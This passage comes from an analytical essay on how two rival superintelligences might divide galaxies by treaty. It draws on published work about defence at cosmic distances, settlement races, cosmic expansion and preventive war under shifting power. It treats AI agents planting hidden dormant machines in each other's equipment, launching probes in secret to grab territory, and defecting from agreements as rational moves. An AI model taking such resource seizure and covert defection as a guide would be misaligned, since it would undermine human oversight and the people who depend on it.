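The protection weakens quickly as the distance shrinks. In the table below, the warning is what the defender gets if it sees the launch. The drift is how far a habitat strays from its predicted position if it changes speed by one meter per second while the laser's aim goes out of date.

| Distance between rivals | Warning of a projectile at 0.9c | Age of the laser's aim on arrival | Drift of the habitat | Transmitter width for a 300 km spot |
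|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 million light years (Andromeda) | 280,000 years | 5 million years | 158 billion km | 96 million km |
| 50,000 light years (half a galaxy) | 5,600 years | 100,000 years | 3.2 billion km | 1.9 million km |
| 10 light years (nearby stars) | 13 months | 20 years | 630,000 km | 385 km |
| 5 light-hours (one solar system) | 33 minutes | 10 hours | 36 km | 22 m |

Within a galaxy, Millidge finds attack and defense much more evenly balanced, with a small advantage for a defender that scatters and keeps moving. His roughly thousand-kilometer transmitters would work at the distance of nearby stars. A habitat could still dodge, and a 300 km beam would need over four million shots to cover its possible positions, but that may be feasible, unlike the earlier figure of 280 quadrillion. Projectiles are also harder to pick out because space inside a galaxy is more cluttered than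 the space around it.

Dodging barely works within a single solar system. The habitat in the table would have to change its speed by more than 8 meters per second every ten hours to be sure of leaving the beam, and no fuel supply would last millions of years at that rate. Half an hour's warning of a projectile is enough time to fire at it, though perhaps not enough to fire at a thousand arriving together.

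Anders Sandberg, the 2017 paper's lead author, took a similar view in *Anders Sandberg on war in space, whether civilizations age* (2023), an interview with Wiblin. He thinks war is unlikely at some scales but not at others. Someone on Mars is hard to hit today, since a missile takes months to get there and the target can move. In Earth orbit everything is close together and moving fast, so lasers, missiles and debris are all very dangerous. He does not expect safety to rise steadily with distance. Better travel between stars could make each solar system easy to reach again, while at the scale of a galaxy the time needed to set up a conflict may once more protect the defender. He says the matter is very unclear and depends partly on physics.

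A split is least stable on a single planet. Light can reach the far side in less than a tenth of a second, and neither party can move its territory out of the way. Gwern's *Colder War* lists what made a first strike so tempting early in the Cold War. An attacker could strike everywhere at once, each strike would be devastating, and the victim could neither block the attack nor react in time to retaliate. Missile submarines close to a capital could finish an attack within half an hour, and Gwern sees no practical defense against more than a few missiles. Superintelligences might build a better defense, but they would presumably also build better missiles. A first-strike advantage narrows the range of splits that hold.

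Dispersal can help even here. Inkstick's *With Starlink, Ukraine Is Making Space a Defensive Domain* argues that constellations of thousands of satellites are shifting the balance in orbit decisively toward defense. An attacker that destroys satellites one at a time would need thousands of shots to disable such a constellation. Dispersal may not protect against debris, which does not have to be aimed. Factories and power plants on the ground are also much harder to disperse this way.

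Two superintelligences that began on the same planet would therefore start at the most dangerous distance, and they would reach safer distances only if their agreement lasted while they traveled apart.

### Where to draw the line

The shape of a border matters as well as its length. A party whose territory lies inside its rival's faces attack from every side, and Sandberg and colleagues estimate when that attack would pay. They use Lanchester's square law, an old model of battle in which each side loses units at a rate proportional to the number of enemy units still fighting. The defender holds a sphere of radius r. News of the war spreads through the surrounding civilization at the speed of light, so the forces arriving at the front grow with the square of the time since it began, and the total cost of sending them grows with the cube. The defender holds out for a time proportional to r^(2/3),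 which makes the attacker's cost proportional to

α^(3/2) r² / η^(3/2)

where α is the defender's firepower and η is the efficiency with which the attacker can transport its weapons. The value of the territory grows as r³. Doubling the radius therefore multiplies the cost of conquest by 4 and the prize by 8.

So a small enclave may be safe because it isn't worth attacking, while a large one is a tempting target. Better weapons can offset this, since an attacker needs eight times the resources if the defender quadruples its firepower. The same increase applies if transport is only a quarter as efficient. The estimate comes from a footnote and gives only proportions, not the radius at which an attack becomes worthwhile. Still, it suggests that a treaty should not leave either party with a large territory surrounded by the other's.

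Two big civilizations that meet along a border are in a better position. Distant help takes a long time to arrive, so at first each can fight only with what it has nearby. Sandberg and colleagues expect the two to be nearly evenly matched there, with the smaller one slightly disadvantaged because its surface curves more. So in a 60-40 split, the larger party's extra resources would matter little at the start of a war but more as it went on.

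A border that splits a galaxy in half would not keep its shape, because stars near the center complete their orbits sooner than stars farther out. Over hundreds of millions of years, the two halves would wind into each other, and each party would end up with the other's stars all around it. A border at a fixed distance from the center would last longer, but it would put one party inside the other, which is risky by the Lanchester estimate. If the parties have to share a galaxy, they might do better to divide it star by star, though every holding would then need its own defenses.

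Galaxies make better units because the gaps between them are wide and contain little to fight over or build with. The best gaps are those that will keep growing. The expansion of the universe is accelerating and will eventually separate all galaxies that gravity does not bind together. Sandberg and colleagues estimate that this will happen to typical clusters in roughly 100 billion years, and note that a civilization afraid of invasion would value these "exponentially growing moats". Once the gap is wide enough, no attacker can cross it, however strong, and neither party has to trust or watch the other. The Milky Way and Andromeda will never get this protection from each other, because gravity binds them together.

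A border between groups of galaxies therefore looks best, with each party taking whole groups. But the parties would have to keep the peace for something like 100 billion years before cosmic expansion put them out of each other's reach. The same expansion would also cut each party's own groups off from one another, a serious loss for an agent whose goal requires them to stay in touch. And the parties would first have to reach those galaxies, possibly in a race.

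### What the analysis leaves out

Defense takes few resources in the galaxy Millidge describes only because its owner gives up its best machines. If the most productive structures are big and unable to dodge, as Dyson spheres are, a party can either run them and stay exposed or do without them and produce less. Any accounting of defense should include that lost output. A party that trusted the split enough to concentrate its industry would outproduce a cautious rival, but it would also tempt that rival to strike first.

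Millidge also sets aside espionage and cyberattack, and assumes a unified civilization that corrects its own errors well enough to resist hostile ideas. Distance offers little protection against these threats, since sending a signal takes very few resources. He expects defense to win in cyberspace in the long run, because the mathematics of encryption strongly favors the defender when the sides are evenly matched. In 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, found that AI systems were rapidly getting better at carrying out cyberattacks without human help. This suggests that cyberattacks could be a serious threat in the years before maturity, but it doesn't show whether they would remain one once both sides can find and repair nearly every flaw in their own software.

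Infiltration may be harder to rule out. Two parties that once shared a planet or a solar system would have had many chances to hide dormant machines in each other's equipment before they separated. Such machines would already be inside the defended area, which Millidge's invaders struggle to reach, and would face almost no lag. Without verification after the split, each party could search only its own share, and it would have to find every hidden machine.

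Millidge says that the outcome would be unpredictable if wormholes or faster-than-light travel turn out to be possible, since the defender's advantage comes mainly from the time an attack takes to arrive. Two parties would know whether that advantage was real once they reached technological maturity, but they would have to guess if they drew up a treaty earlier.

Some threats might defeat any border. In *Introduction to the Vulnerable Universe Hypothesis*, Jordan Stone considers dangers that could destroy a civilization spread across a galaxy. One is vacuum decay, the scorched-earth option in Alexander's example. A sufficiently energetic experiment would tip empty space into a more stable state, and the change would spread at the speed of light, altering the physics of everything it reached. Another is strange matter, a hypothetical substance that might convert ordinary matter on contact.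 Stone expects space to favor the defender in ordinary war. But he puts the chance that such dangers are real at between 20 and 70 percent, depending on the day, and suspects that at least half of them are undiscovered. He presents both figures as personal guesses.

A paperclip maker would gain nothing from vacuum decay, so the danger comes from an accident, from a party that is losing a war, or from an agent that would rather have nothing exist than let its rival's projects continue. According to the philosopher Toby Ord, whom Stone quotes, if 100 billion settled star systems can each trigger a disaster that nobody can defend against, the galaxy faces as much risk in one century as a single system would in 100 billion centuries. A split between two unified agents is much safer because only two parties could decide to trigger such a disaster, but this holds only if each keeps control of all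 its distant outposts.

Cosmic expansion might offer some protection even against vacuum decay. In the 2023 interview, Sandberg described vacuum decay as only a local problem on the largest scales, because the universe is expanding too fast for the destruction to reach all of it. A party could survive decay that its rival triggered by mistake if their shares were already too far apart for the destruction to cross, but not if both were in the same group of galaxies.

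## Claims to territory nobody has reached yet

The safest borders run between groups of galaxies, but two superintelligences that sign a treaty early would not yet own any galaxies. They might hold one solar system or a few thousand stars between them. Nearly everything worth dividing would still be unreached. Armstrong and Sandberg (2013) estimated in *Eternity in six hours* that probes leaving our solar system at 99 percent of the speed of light could reach about 4 billion galaxies. A treaty that divided only the Milky Way would cover less than a billionth of them.

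A treaty that leaves the frontier open could fail even if it divided present holdings fairly. In the earlier example, both sides prefer peace as long as A's share of everything at stake is between 0.5 and 0.7. Suppose they divide their present holdings 60-40, and A then reaches most of the frontier first, so that its share of the total ends up close to 1. B expects 0.3 from a war, so if it foresees this, it would rather fight now than sign.

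An early lead might also be permanent. The philosopher William MacAskill discusses this in *Better Futures*, a series of essays from the research organization Forethought. Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025) lists strong defense-dominance among the things that could make a balance of power last forever. Forethought's *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone* argues that if star systems are much easier to hold than to take, their first owners could keep them indefinitely, and the final allocation would depend heavily on the first one even after trades and gifts. *How to make the future better* adds that a country or company could turn a temporary technological lead into lasting superiority just by grabbing unowned resources in the solar system, which has roughly a billion times as much energy as the sunlight reaching Earth. These arguments are about what could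 happen and have no model behind them, but they show that defense-dominance protects an unfair grab just as well as a fair split.

The weaker side may have little power to stop the grab. In a forum comment about two human superpowers, Stone doubted that the weaker one could convincingly threaten mutual destruction to get half the galaxy, partly because its leaders want to keep their positions. A superintelligence that could bind itself to carry out the threat would be in a stronger position.

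### What it takes to claim a galaxy

Armstrong and Sandberg wanted to show that colonizing other galaxies is not much harder than colonizing other stars. Their plan begins with a square kilometer of solar panels on Mercury, which powers a mine. The mine launches material into orbit, and factories turn it into solar collectors that beam power back to the mine. Because each round of building speeds up the next, they calculate that dismantling the whole planet would take about 31 years, with most of the mass leaving in the last four. The collectors would then surround the Sun and turn a third of its output into useful power.

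That power drives launchers that fling out self-replicating probes. Each probe carries a 30-gram replicator and a rocket to stop it at its destination. When it arrives, it builds its own collectors and sends probes to the other stars in that galaxy. Armstrong and Sandberg worked through three kinds of rocket:

| Braking rocket | Launch speed | Mass of each probe | Galaxies in reach | Probes sent to each galaxy | Time to power all the launches |
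|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fission | 0.5c | 35 tons | 116 million | 2 | 30 minutes |
| Fusion | 0.8c | 15 tons | 762 million | 2 | 6 hours |
| Antimatter | 0.99c | 5 kg | 4.13 billion | 40 | 2.3 hours |

The extra probes allow for losses from collisions with dust. A 30-gram replicator may be too optimistic, so they also considered one of 500 tons, the size of a cautious design from 1980. Powering the launches then takes between about 900 and 11,400 years, which is still very short on a cosmic scale. They consider their assumptions about dust and rocket efficiency the weakest. If large dust grains were ten times as common as they assume, it would be hard for probes to get beyond the Local Group (the Milky Way, Andromeda and their smaller neighbors).

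If the estimate is anywhere near right, a party could break a frontier treaty using a few hours of one star's energy. Armstrong and Sandberg think a civilization could settle the universe discreetly with only slightly more trouble than doing it openly. They also describe how fear could lead two civilizations to launch probes even if both would be happy to leave the universe empty. Neither wants to risk the other taking it, and each knows the other thinks the same way. Launching takes so little energy that both do it. The probes might only stand guard, but the other side would have good reason to see them as an attack.

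### The settlement race

In *Burning the Cosmic Commons* (1998), the economist Robin Hanson modeled space colonization when nobody can reserve territory in advance. In his model, a wave of "seeds" land at "oases", such as stars, grow into colonies, and send out more seeds. The first seed to land at an oasis keeps it. Hanson assumed this rule because he could not see how anyone would enforce a claim to an empty star when the settlers travel at a large fraction of the speed of light.

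Suppose each colony launches N seeds, and D seeds have to leave for one to survive the trip. Each colony then has G = N/D successors. If each hop covers a distance x, and T is the time from one landing to the next, including the time spent growing, the line of colonies advances at speed x/T. Now suppose the colonies at the very front have two successors each. Some of them could get ahead of the rest by launching sooner, with fewer resources, and having only 1.5 successors on average. Others could then overtake them by launching sooner still. This stops only when G = 1 at the front, where settlers move as fast as they can without dying out, and all the growth at each colony goes into replacing the seeds lost on the way to the next.

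Settlers who spend less time at each star before moving on can reach far more territory. If they spend 100 years at each star and then travel 10 light years at half the speed of light, they advance at an average of 0.083c, compared with 0.25c if they spend only 20 years. At any later date, the slower settlers have covered a sphere a third as wide, with less than 4 percent of the volume.

Hanson found that settlers at the front would also give up a lot to make their seeds tougher. If the risk of losing a seed is the same for every light year it travels, a million seeds that are twice as tough do as well as a trillion ordinary ones. Colonists who fall behind still want to catch up, so they leave as soon as they can and abandon anything that grows too slowly. He compares the result to a wildfire that burns the kindling and leaves the thick trunks.

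Hanson's model applies only if settlers differ in their goals, colonies are free to act on those differences, and the fastest have enough time to take over the front. Hanson also kept technology constant, ignored differences in how hard an oasis is to defend, and left property rights and other coordination between colonies for later work. In *Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier* (2008), Hanson later argued that the outcome depends on how strongly our descendants coordinate during a crucial era.

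Two superintelligences might avoid this kind of selection. If every copy of A keeps exactly A's goal, there are no hastier copies to take over the front. Hanson's settlers travel in short hops, so their goals can drift over many generations. Armstrong and Sandberg make the related objection that if probes fly directly to their targets, at most two steps separate the original civilization from any colony.

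But two agents can also race on purpose. Sandberg (2018), in *Space races*, considered two groups that start from the same place at the same time. If each can see what the other is doing, the richer group takes everything, because it can send equally heavy probes to the same targets and use its extra resources to make them faster. A 60-40 split of present holdings could therefore give the richer group nearly all of the unclaimed territory.

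The poorer group can fight back by concentrating on a few targets. The richer group will do the same if it finds out, so secrecy and random choices become valuable. The poorer group can also collect nearby resources before launching. In one of Sandberg's examples, the richer group has 80 percent of a solar system's resources and launches at once at 0.83c, reaching a target 200 light years away after 240 years. The poorer group can travel at only 0.55c, so launching at once would get it there after 361 years. If it harvests the stars around it first, it can arrive after 214. To beat the richer group, it has to harvest for between about 7 and 40 years, and the plan works only because the richer group made the mistake of leaving those stars alone.

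Dust and radiation limit how fast a probe can safely travel. Once both groups reach that limit, more resources let them send extra probes, which Sandberg compares to lottery tickets. He expects the energy spent on speed to be tiny compared with what lies within reach, so he does not think a race has to use up the shared resources, as Hanson feared. A conflict could still waste resources by pushing both sides to use them early. Sandberg and his colleagues had argued that resources may be worth up to 10^30 times more in the far future than they are today.

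*Homogeneous cosmology with aggressively expanding civilizations* (Olson, 2015) modeled many civilizations that start at different times and places. The fastest expanders tended to end up with most of the universe, even when slow ones appeared much more often. Both Olson and Sandberg assume that nobody retakes a settled region, in Sandberg's case because the owner could destroy its resources first.

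### Rules for dividing it

A treaty can take away the reason to race for a galaxy by settling who owns it before anyone gets there. The main options differ in what each side must not do and in whether anyone would be there to see either side cheat.

| Rule | What counts as a breach | Who could notice |
|---|---|---|
| First arrival | Attacking a place the other side has settled | The settlers under attack |
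| Sectors of the sky | Settling anything beyond the agreed boundary | The owner's probes on arrival, or an observer near the launch |
| Named galaxies | Settling a galaxy on the other side's list | The owner's probes on arrival, or an observer near the launch |
| Fixed fractions of every region | Taking more than the agreed fraction of a galaxy or group | The other side's colony in the same region |

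Giving territory to whoever arrives first is the easiest rule to keep, because neither side promises anything about space nobody has reached. But the two sides would still race for territory, which favors the richer one. The treaty would also have to specify which reference frame to use for deciding who arrived first. If two probes land on opposite sides of a galaxy 100,000 light years wide, less than 100,000 years apart, then under relativity, observers moving at different speeds can disagree about which landed first.

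Sectors suit two parties that start from the same place. They divide the sky into two cones, 60-40 or in any other ratio, and their probes spread outward without needing to cross paths. Galaxies near the boundary are a problem because they move. One drifting at 300 km per second would travel about 10 million light years in 10 billion years, far enough to enter the other party's sector.

A list of named galaxies avoids that dispute. With two parties, the list needs one bit per galaxy, so 4 billion galaxies would fit in about half a gigabyte, and every probe could carry a copy. But stars make up less than 10 percent of the universe's ordinary matter, according to Olson, and most of the rest is thin gas in and between the galaxies. The parties would also have to assign the gas, perhaps by giving each region of space to the owner of the nearest listed galaxy.

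A split by fixed fractions gives each party part of every galaxy. Arriving early gains very little, since the first settler has to leave the other party's portion alone, and the two parties' colonies can watch each other at close range. This depends on both parties arriving. If B's probes all fail on the way, A's colony could keep everything, and B might never find out. The split also puts the rivals close together in every galaxy, where distance doesn't protect them from each other.

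Sectors and lists keep the rivals apart, but they leave nobody on the spot to stop a trespasser. Consider a galaxy 1 billion light years away in A's sector, and ignore the expansion of the universe for now. A launches a probe at 0.8c, which will take 1.25 billion years. A probe at 0.9c takes 1.11 billion, so B can launch up to 139 million years later and still get there first. The general rule, which Sandberg also uses, is that a delay of d is acceptable if

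L(1/v1 − 1/v2) > d

where L is the distance and v1 and v2 are the speeds of the slower and faster probes.

B's probe needs about 1.9 times as much kinetic energy per kilogram as A's, and it also has to stop. With a perfect rocket, the extra braking fuel raises the launch energy to nearly three times that of A's probe for the same payload. With the fusion rocket Sandberg describes, it would be about 45 times. This is a real obstacle, but one galaxy might be worth many times the extra energy, and a magnetic sail would avoid the need for most of it.

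If B launches 100 million years after A, B's probe arrives 39 million years before A's. News of B's landing reaches A's probe only about 22 million years before it arrives. The probe then has to use whatever it brought along to challenge a colony that has had 39 million years to fortify itself. The news reaches A's home a billion years after B's landing.

A could respond with a probe at 0.95c, which would take 58 million years less than B's to make the trip, but this works only if A learns of B's launch in time. Two parties in one solar system might see each other's launches within hours, but if B launches from an outpost 60 million light years from the nearest A colony, A will find out too late. A would do better to send its probes at close to the maximum speed from the start, because nothing launched more than about 10 million years after a 0.99c probe can overtake it on this trip. So even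 a party with an undisputed title to half the sky has a reason to hurry, unless its probes or some enforcer can expel trespassers who arrive early.

### How cosmic expansion closes the border

Target galaxies move away as the universe expands. Light leaving today can eventually reach galaxies that are now up to 16.6 billion light years away, according to *A causal limit to communication within an expanding cosmological civilization* (Olson, 2022). Each year of delay shrinks that distance by one light year and the reachable volume by about one part in 5.5 billion. Of Armstrong and Sandberg's 4 billion galaxies, a bit less than one is permanently lost per year.

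That loss is small enough to leave time for careful negotiation. Negotiating for a million years would lose about 0.02 percent of the frontier. *How to make the future better* suggests that humanity might want to delay widespread space settlement to keep its options open, and on these figures a delay of centuries would lose almost nothing if everyone waited. The main danger is that a rival won't wait. Sandberg notes that over a billion light years, it is worth waiting a year to gain a billionth of the speed of light, so racers may hold back until their technology stops improving. But the richer side would win a race that started then, so the poorer side is tempted to launch early and in secret.

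Expansion also limits how much the parties can talk. Olson treats the 16.6 billion light years as a budget. Traveling to a galaxy at distance R and speed v uses up R/v of it, and each later signal between that galaxy and home uses up another R. The number of signals, n, therefore satisfies

R/v + nR = 16.6 billion light years

For NGC 300, which Olson gives as the nearest large galaxy outside the Local Group, R is about 6 million light years and n is about 2,770. Because n counts one-way messages, this allows about 1,385 questions with answers. The first message takes 6 million years, and later ones take longer as the gap widens. For the Perseus-Pisces supercluster, 230 million light years away, n is around 70. Two parties that far apart could hardly settle a dispute by negotiation, so their colonies would have to apply the treaty on their own.

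If settlers travel at 0.9c, colonies more than about 7.9 billion light years away can never send anything home, not even a message. Those colonies make up 85 percent of everything the settlers will ever settle. Olson points out that a superintelligence that cared only about its home region would gain nothing from expanding that far. It could give those galaxies to a rival and ask for something nearer in return.

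Territory this distant should be unusually easy to bargain over because, unlike the Finnish islands, it would not help its new owner demand more. If A lets B have galaxies from which nothing can ever return, B cannot use them against A's home, though it could still use them against any colonies A has in the same part of the sky.

Sandberg again assumes a rough figure of 100 billion years for groups of galaxies to pass out of each other's reach. The date calculated from Olson's cosmological figures depends on the distance. The last signal from the Milky Way that could ever reach NGC 300 would leave about 140 billion years from now. For Perseus-Pisces the date is about 75 billion years from now, and for a galaxy 1 billion light years away it is about 50 billion. An attack fleet would have to leave earlier than a signal, but only about 2 billion years earlier if it can keep up a speed of 0.9c.

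The split is in danger from the time one side settles a territory until that territory is too isolated for the other side to reach. If A sends settlers to Perseus-Pisces at 0.9c, they arrive in about 260 million years. B could then launch an attack from the Milky Way at almost any time in the next 70 billion years, about five times the present age of the universe. For the split to have a 90 percent chance of lasting that long, the risk of a breach would have to average less than about one in seven billion per century.

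How long territory stays in danger depends on its distance from the rival's nearest base, so the shape of the division matters. If the parties take alternate groups of galaxies, almost every group has a rival perhaps 10 million light years away and stays within its reach for nearly 130 billion years. If they cut the sky in half instead, only about 5 percent of each side's territory is within 500 million light years of the boundary. The rest is out of the rival's reach in about 60 billion years, and until then each side can concentrate its guards near the boundary.

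The Local Group would remain a problem because gravity will hold it together, so two agents that both started there would stay neighbors forever unless one moved out. A few extra groups of galaxies elsewhere would more than compensate the agent that left. But it would have to give up its strongest base while its new territory was still a scattering of young colonies, which the agent that stayed could attack for tens of billions of years.

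## Growth that shifts the balance of power after the split

Two parties that start in the same solar system may stay within each other's reach for tens of billions of years, during which one may grow much faster than the other. Suppose A finds better ways to build and becomes far stronger than it was at signing. It could then renege and demand part of B's share. B may also see this coming and start what political scientists call a preventive war, attacking while it still has a good chance of winning.

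Growth that shifts the balance of power after the split creates a commitment problem. *Commitment Problems and Preventive War*, from Political Violence at a Glance, explains that when one state is rising, both states would prefer a guarantee that it won't exploit its future strength, but both know the guarantee will be worthless once it dominates.

### When decline makes war pay

Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, worked out how large a coming shift in power has to be to cause war. A version of his condition follows from the bargaining model. As before, A's chance of winning, p, is 0.6 and war costs each side 0.1. Suppose growth will later raise A's chance to p′.

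If B fights now, it expects 1 − p − cB, which is 0.3. If B waits, A will be able to get p′ − cA by fighting and won't settle for less, so B can keep at most 1 − p′ + cA. B does better to fight now if

1 − p − cB > 1 − p′ + cA

which simplifies to

p′ − p > cA + cB

B therefore does better by attacking now if the shift in A's favor is larger than the combined costs of war, which are 0.2 here. If A's chance of winning will rise to 0.85, B can keep at most 0.25 by waiting, so it attacks. If A's chance will rise only to 0.75, B could keep as much as 0.35, and peace is possible. But B would have to expect A not to demand as much as it could. A could push B down to 0.15 before B preferred war, and if B expected that, it would rather fight now.

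Powell's own version gives a slightly higher threshold. He assumes that war destroys a fraction d of everything, and finds that very patient parties fight when the shift multiplied by 1 − d exceeds d. If d is 0.2, they fight when the shift exceeds 0.25, so a rise from 0.6 to 0.85 would be exactly at the threshold.

Patience matters because A can try to compensate B before the shift. In the example with 0.85, A could let B have everything until then, which would be enough if the years before the shift held at least 7 percent of the value B sees in the whole future. A human government might accept this, but an agent that cares equally about each of the next billion years would gain almost nothing from owning everything for 20 years. Giving B the extra resources would also be dangerous for A, because B could turn them into weapons.

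Powell describes the dangerous shifts as large and rapid, but what counts as rapid depends on how patient the parties are. If A's chance of winning a war rises by 0.01 per century for 25 centuries, B ends up with at most 0.25, and its prospects in a war get worse every century it waits. A very patient B therefore has nearly as much reason to attack at the start as it would before a sudden shift of the same size.

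Even without any shift in power, arming can cost so much that war looks cheaper than peace, as in Coe's work. In Powell's version, war looks cheaper to at least one party if each has to spend a tenth of the total resources on defense forever and a war would destroy less than a fifth. In 1953, President Eisenhower worried that the cost of deterring the Soviet Union indefinitely would drive the United States either to war or to some form of dictatorship. Growth can add to this cost, because a defender has to keep strengthening its defenses as its rival gets stronger.

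The evidence that shifting power causes real wars is limited. Powell, in *Commitment Problems and Shifting Power as a Cause of Conflict*, found the strongest statistical support in American state politics, where parties that expect to lose power adopt rules that make their policies harder to reverse. That is weak evidence about rivals with no institutions above them. Fearon and David Laitin studied a closer case, 30 randomly chosen civil wars, and found that wars were more likely to end when foreign support for one side changed. Powell called the importance of shifting power an open question. It is also hard to test. *Shifting Power, Commitment Problems, and Preventive War* points out that researchers need to measure how leaders expected power to change as well as how much power they had.

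### How fast the balance can move

In *When Do Power Shifts Lead to War?*, Monteiro summarizes work with Alexandre Debs, which argues that economic growth alone rarely causes large, rapid shifts in the balance of power between states. Most such shifts come from military investment. Superintelligences may be different because their industry could grow much faster than any human economy.

Suppose instead that B starts with 40 percent of the resources and grows at 30 percent a year, while A starts with 60 percent and grows at 20 percent. B passes A in about five years and has about 77 percent of the total after 20 years.

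If decisiveness, m, is 1, each party's chance of winning equals its share of the resources. After five years, B's chance reaches 0.5, and from then on B would gain by attacking if the treaty still gave it only 40 percent. A can predict this when it signs the treaty. B's chance rises by 0.2 in about ten years, so A gains by attacking immediately if it expects the difference in growth to last longer than that. If m is 3, this threshold is about four years.

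Growth like this can't last long. At 30 percent a year, B would be about 250 billion times its original size after a century. Eventually each party will be using everything in its territory, and a treaty that divides territory 60-40 will then also divide power roughly 60-40.

The period before that could still be dangerous. Suppose each party can grow to 100 times its starting size. B reaches its limit after about 18 years, when it has 73 percent of the total. A keeps growing, catches up after 23 years, and is back to 60 percent after 25. B is stronger for about 18 years before A catches up, and it could use that time to take territory permanently. At B's peak, A could count on keeping at most 37 percent of the total, but A expects a war at the start to be worth 50 percent. So A would still gain by attacking at the start, even though B's lead is temporary.

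Technological maturity removes differences in method, but the balance can still shift if one party uses up its resources faster. For example, A might start with 60 percent of the resources and burn 1 percent of what it has left every million years, while B stays dormant to save its energy for a colder universe. After about 69 million years, A would have burned half its reserves, and its share of the remaining total would have fallen to 43 percent. B would then be the stronger party, although A's territory would also contain less worth taking.

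### Copying the rival

A party that falls behind can adopt whatever is working for its rival. The AI researcher Paul Christiano calls a general form of this idea the strategy-stealing assumption. Under this assumption, a group that starts with a certain fraction of the world's resources can copy everyone else's strategies and so expect to end up with about the same fraction of influence over the future. In the growth example, if A copies B's methods after three years, B's share stops rising at about 46 percent, and the 60-40 treaty survives.

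Christiano discussed many ways in which the assumption might fail. Most of his concern was with humans competing against AIs they hadn't managed to align, a problem that two superintelligences might not have. But some exceptions would still apply:

- A party can't copy what it can't see. Without verification, A might learn of B's methods only after B has used them to pull ahead.
- Light lag delays copying even when B hides nothing. A rival five light years away is always at least five years behind the news, which in this example is enough for B to catch up with A.
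- Some strategies fit only some goals. A paperclip maker can put off making paperclips and reinvest everything, but an agent that wants its population to live well now has to spend resources on that population as it grows.
- Being larger may itself make growth faster, in which case the smaller party can copy every method and still fall behind.

That last exception is most serious before the parties have filled even one solar system. Tom Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, has argued that if growth speeds up as an economy gets larger, an actor that starts with more than half the world's resources and doesn't trade could gain an ever larger share of world output. For example, suppose A starts at 60 and B at 40, both use the same methods, and each party's growth rate is proportional to its size. A then has 67 percent of the total when it has doubled, 86 percent when it has grown tenfold,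 and 98 percent when it has grown a hundredfold.

A head start can be decisive even if the growth rate stays constant. If two equal parties each double their industry in space every month, and one begins three months before the other, the early starter will be eight times as large as the other for as long as both keep growing. If they then run out of unclaimed material, the early starter will have taken 89 percent of it. Stone and MacAskill have both raised the danger of one actor seizing the solar system's resources. That danger depends mainly on how quickly machines in space can copy themselves, which nobody knows.

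Two mature parties that each own thousands of galaxies would have far less growth ahead of them, so a treaty between them would be under less strain. But the parties need a treaty most while they are still growing.

### Signing before anyone knows who will lead

An advantage of early treaties is that each party may agree to share because it might turn out to be the weaker one. Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026) gives an example with the United States and China. Without a deal, each has an even chance of dominating. The winner gets 10,000 units of resources and the loser keeps 1. Each country values every tenfold increase in resources equally, so the gamble is worth only as much to it as a guaranteed 100 units. An equal split would give each of them 5,000.

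This reason to share gets weaker as the winner becomes clearer. At even odds, 98 percent of the resources are left over after each side gets enough to make sharing as good as gambling. That falls to 60 percent when one side has a 90 percent chance of winning, and to 9 percent at 99 percent. Forethought also calculates that waiting lowers the expected gain from a deal, because a move away from even odds reduces the gain more than an equal move toward them increases it. The trailing side has more reason to hurry, but it can offer the leader better terms for signing early.

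Once it is clear which party would have won, that party has a reason to defect, because the treaty now denies it half the prize. In Forethought's example, risk aversion discourages it from doing so. It already has 5,000 units, so victory would only double its holdings, while defeat would leave it with 1 unit. It would break the treaty only if it was more than about 92 percent sure of winning, even if war used up no resources.

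A risk-neutral paperclip maker, by contrast, would value an even chance of 10,000 units at about 5,000, the same as the equal split, so it would gain from the treaty only by avoiding the losses of war. If it would lose 1,000 units by fighting, win or lose, it would break an equal split once its chance of winning passed 60 percent. Treaties signed under uncertainty are therefore much safer between cautious agents than between agents that value resources in proportion to their quantity.

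### Keeping the treaty in step with power

One remedy is to cap each party's growth. In the usual case, with m at 1 and war costs of 0.1 each, a 60-40 treaty holds as long as A's chance of winning stays between 0.5 and 0.7. Either party could then exceed its cap by about 50 percent before it gained by attacking. If m is 3 and the treaty matches each party's chance of winning, the weaker party would gain by attacking after exceeding its cap by only about 18 percent.

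Forethought suggests that the parties could instead grow in proportion, with each responding to small breaches by the other. This requires that each can observe the other's strength, that no single breach is decisive, and that both care enough about the future. Forethought compares this to the SALT and START nuclear arms treaties, which relied on satellites and inspections, but warns that a party might easily build the key technologies in secret. In a split without verification, almost by definition, the parties cannot observe each other's strength.

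In Debs and Monteiro's model, peace always prevails if a state's military investment is perfectly visible. Rivals would respond to any investment large enough to shift the balance by attacking before the balance shifted, so the state doesn't make one. Preventive war over such an investment can happen only if rivals are unsure whether the state is making it. The parties to a split would bring that uncertainty back if they ended inspections.

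Measuring strength might be difficult even with access. Goldstein, in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, expects the difficulty of measuring AI capabilities to be one source of conflict between AIs and humans. Superintelligences would be much better at judging each other, but also much better at hiding things.

A treaty could also allow growth and adjust the shares to match. This removes the stronger party's reason to attack, but it can make the weaker party more likely to attack early. Suppose A's chance of winning a war is going to rise to 0.75, and the treaty will then give A a 0.75 share. B would be left with 0.25, but it expects 0.3 from fighting now, so it attacks. A treaty that adjusted the shares more slowly could avoid this war. With exact matching, B attacks before any shift larger than its own war costs, 0.1. If the treaty instead gives A only the least it would accept, the limit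 rises to 0.2, so the shares should lag behind the change in power.

An adjustable treaty, like any treaty that the parties keep reopening, rewards arming, and each transfer of territory makes the stronger party stronger still. The parties would also need to agree on how strong each one is. Fearon notes that a rising state may seek a war to show that it is more powerful than others realize, and that a state in apparent decline may fight to show that it is stronger than it looks. Without inspections, an adjustable treaty could tempt the parties to fight for the same reason.

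Changing the division in small steps might be safer. Powell discusses a model of Fearon's in which territory is a source of power. In each round, A demands some territory, and B must accept or fight. If A's chance of winning a war changes smoothly with its territory, the two never fight, because A keeps each demand small enough that B does no better by fighting.

However, that peace could leave B with nothing. Suppose each party's chance of winning equals its share, war would cost B a tenth of the total, and each round matters 1 percent less than the one before. Starting from a 60-40 split, A can take 0.1 percent of the total in each round. After about 300 rounds, B is down to 10 percent, which is no more than a war would cost it, and A can take the rest at once. If the parties are more patient, so that each round matters only 0.01 percent less than the one before, this takes about 30,000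 rounds. B is vulnerable in this model because it can respond to even a tiny theft only with all-out war.

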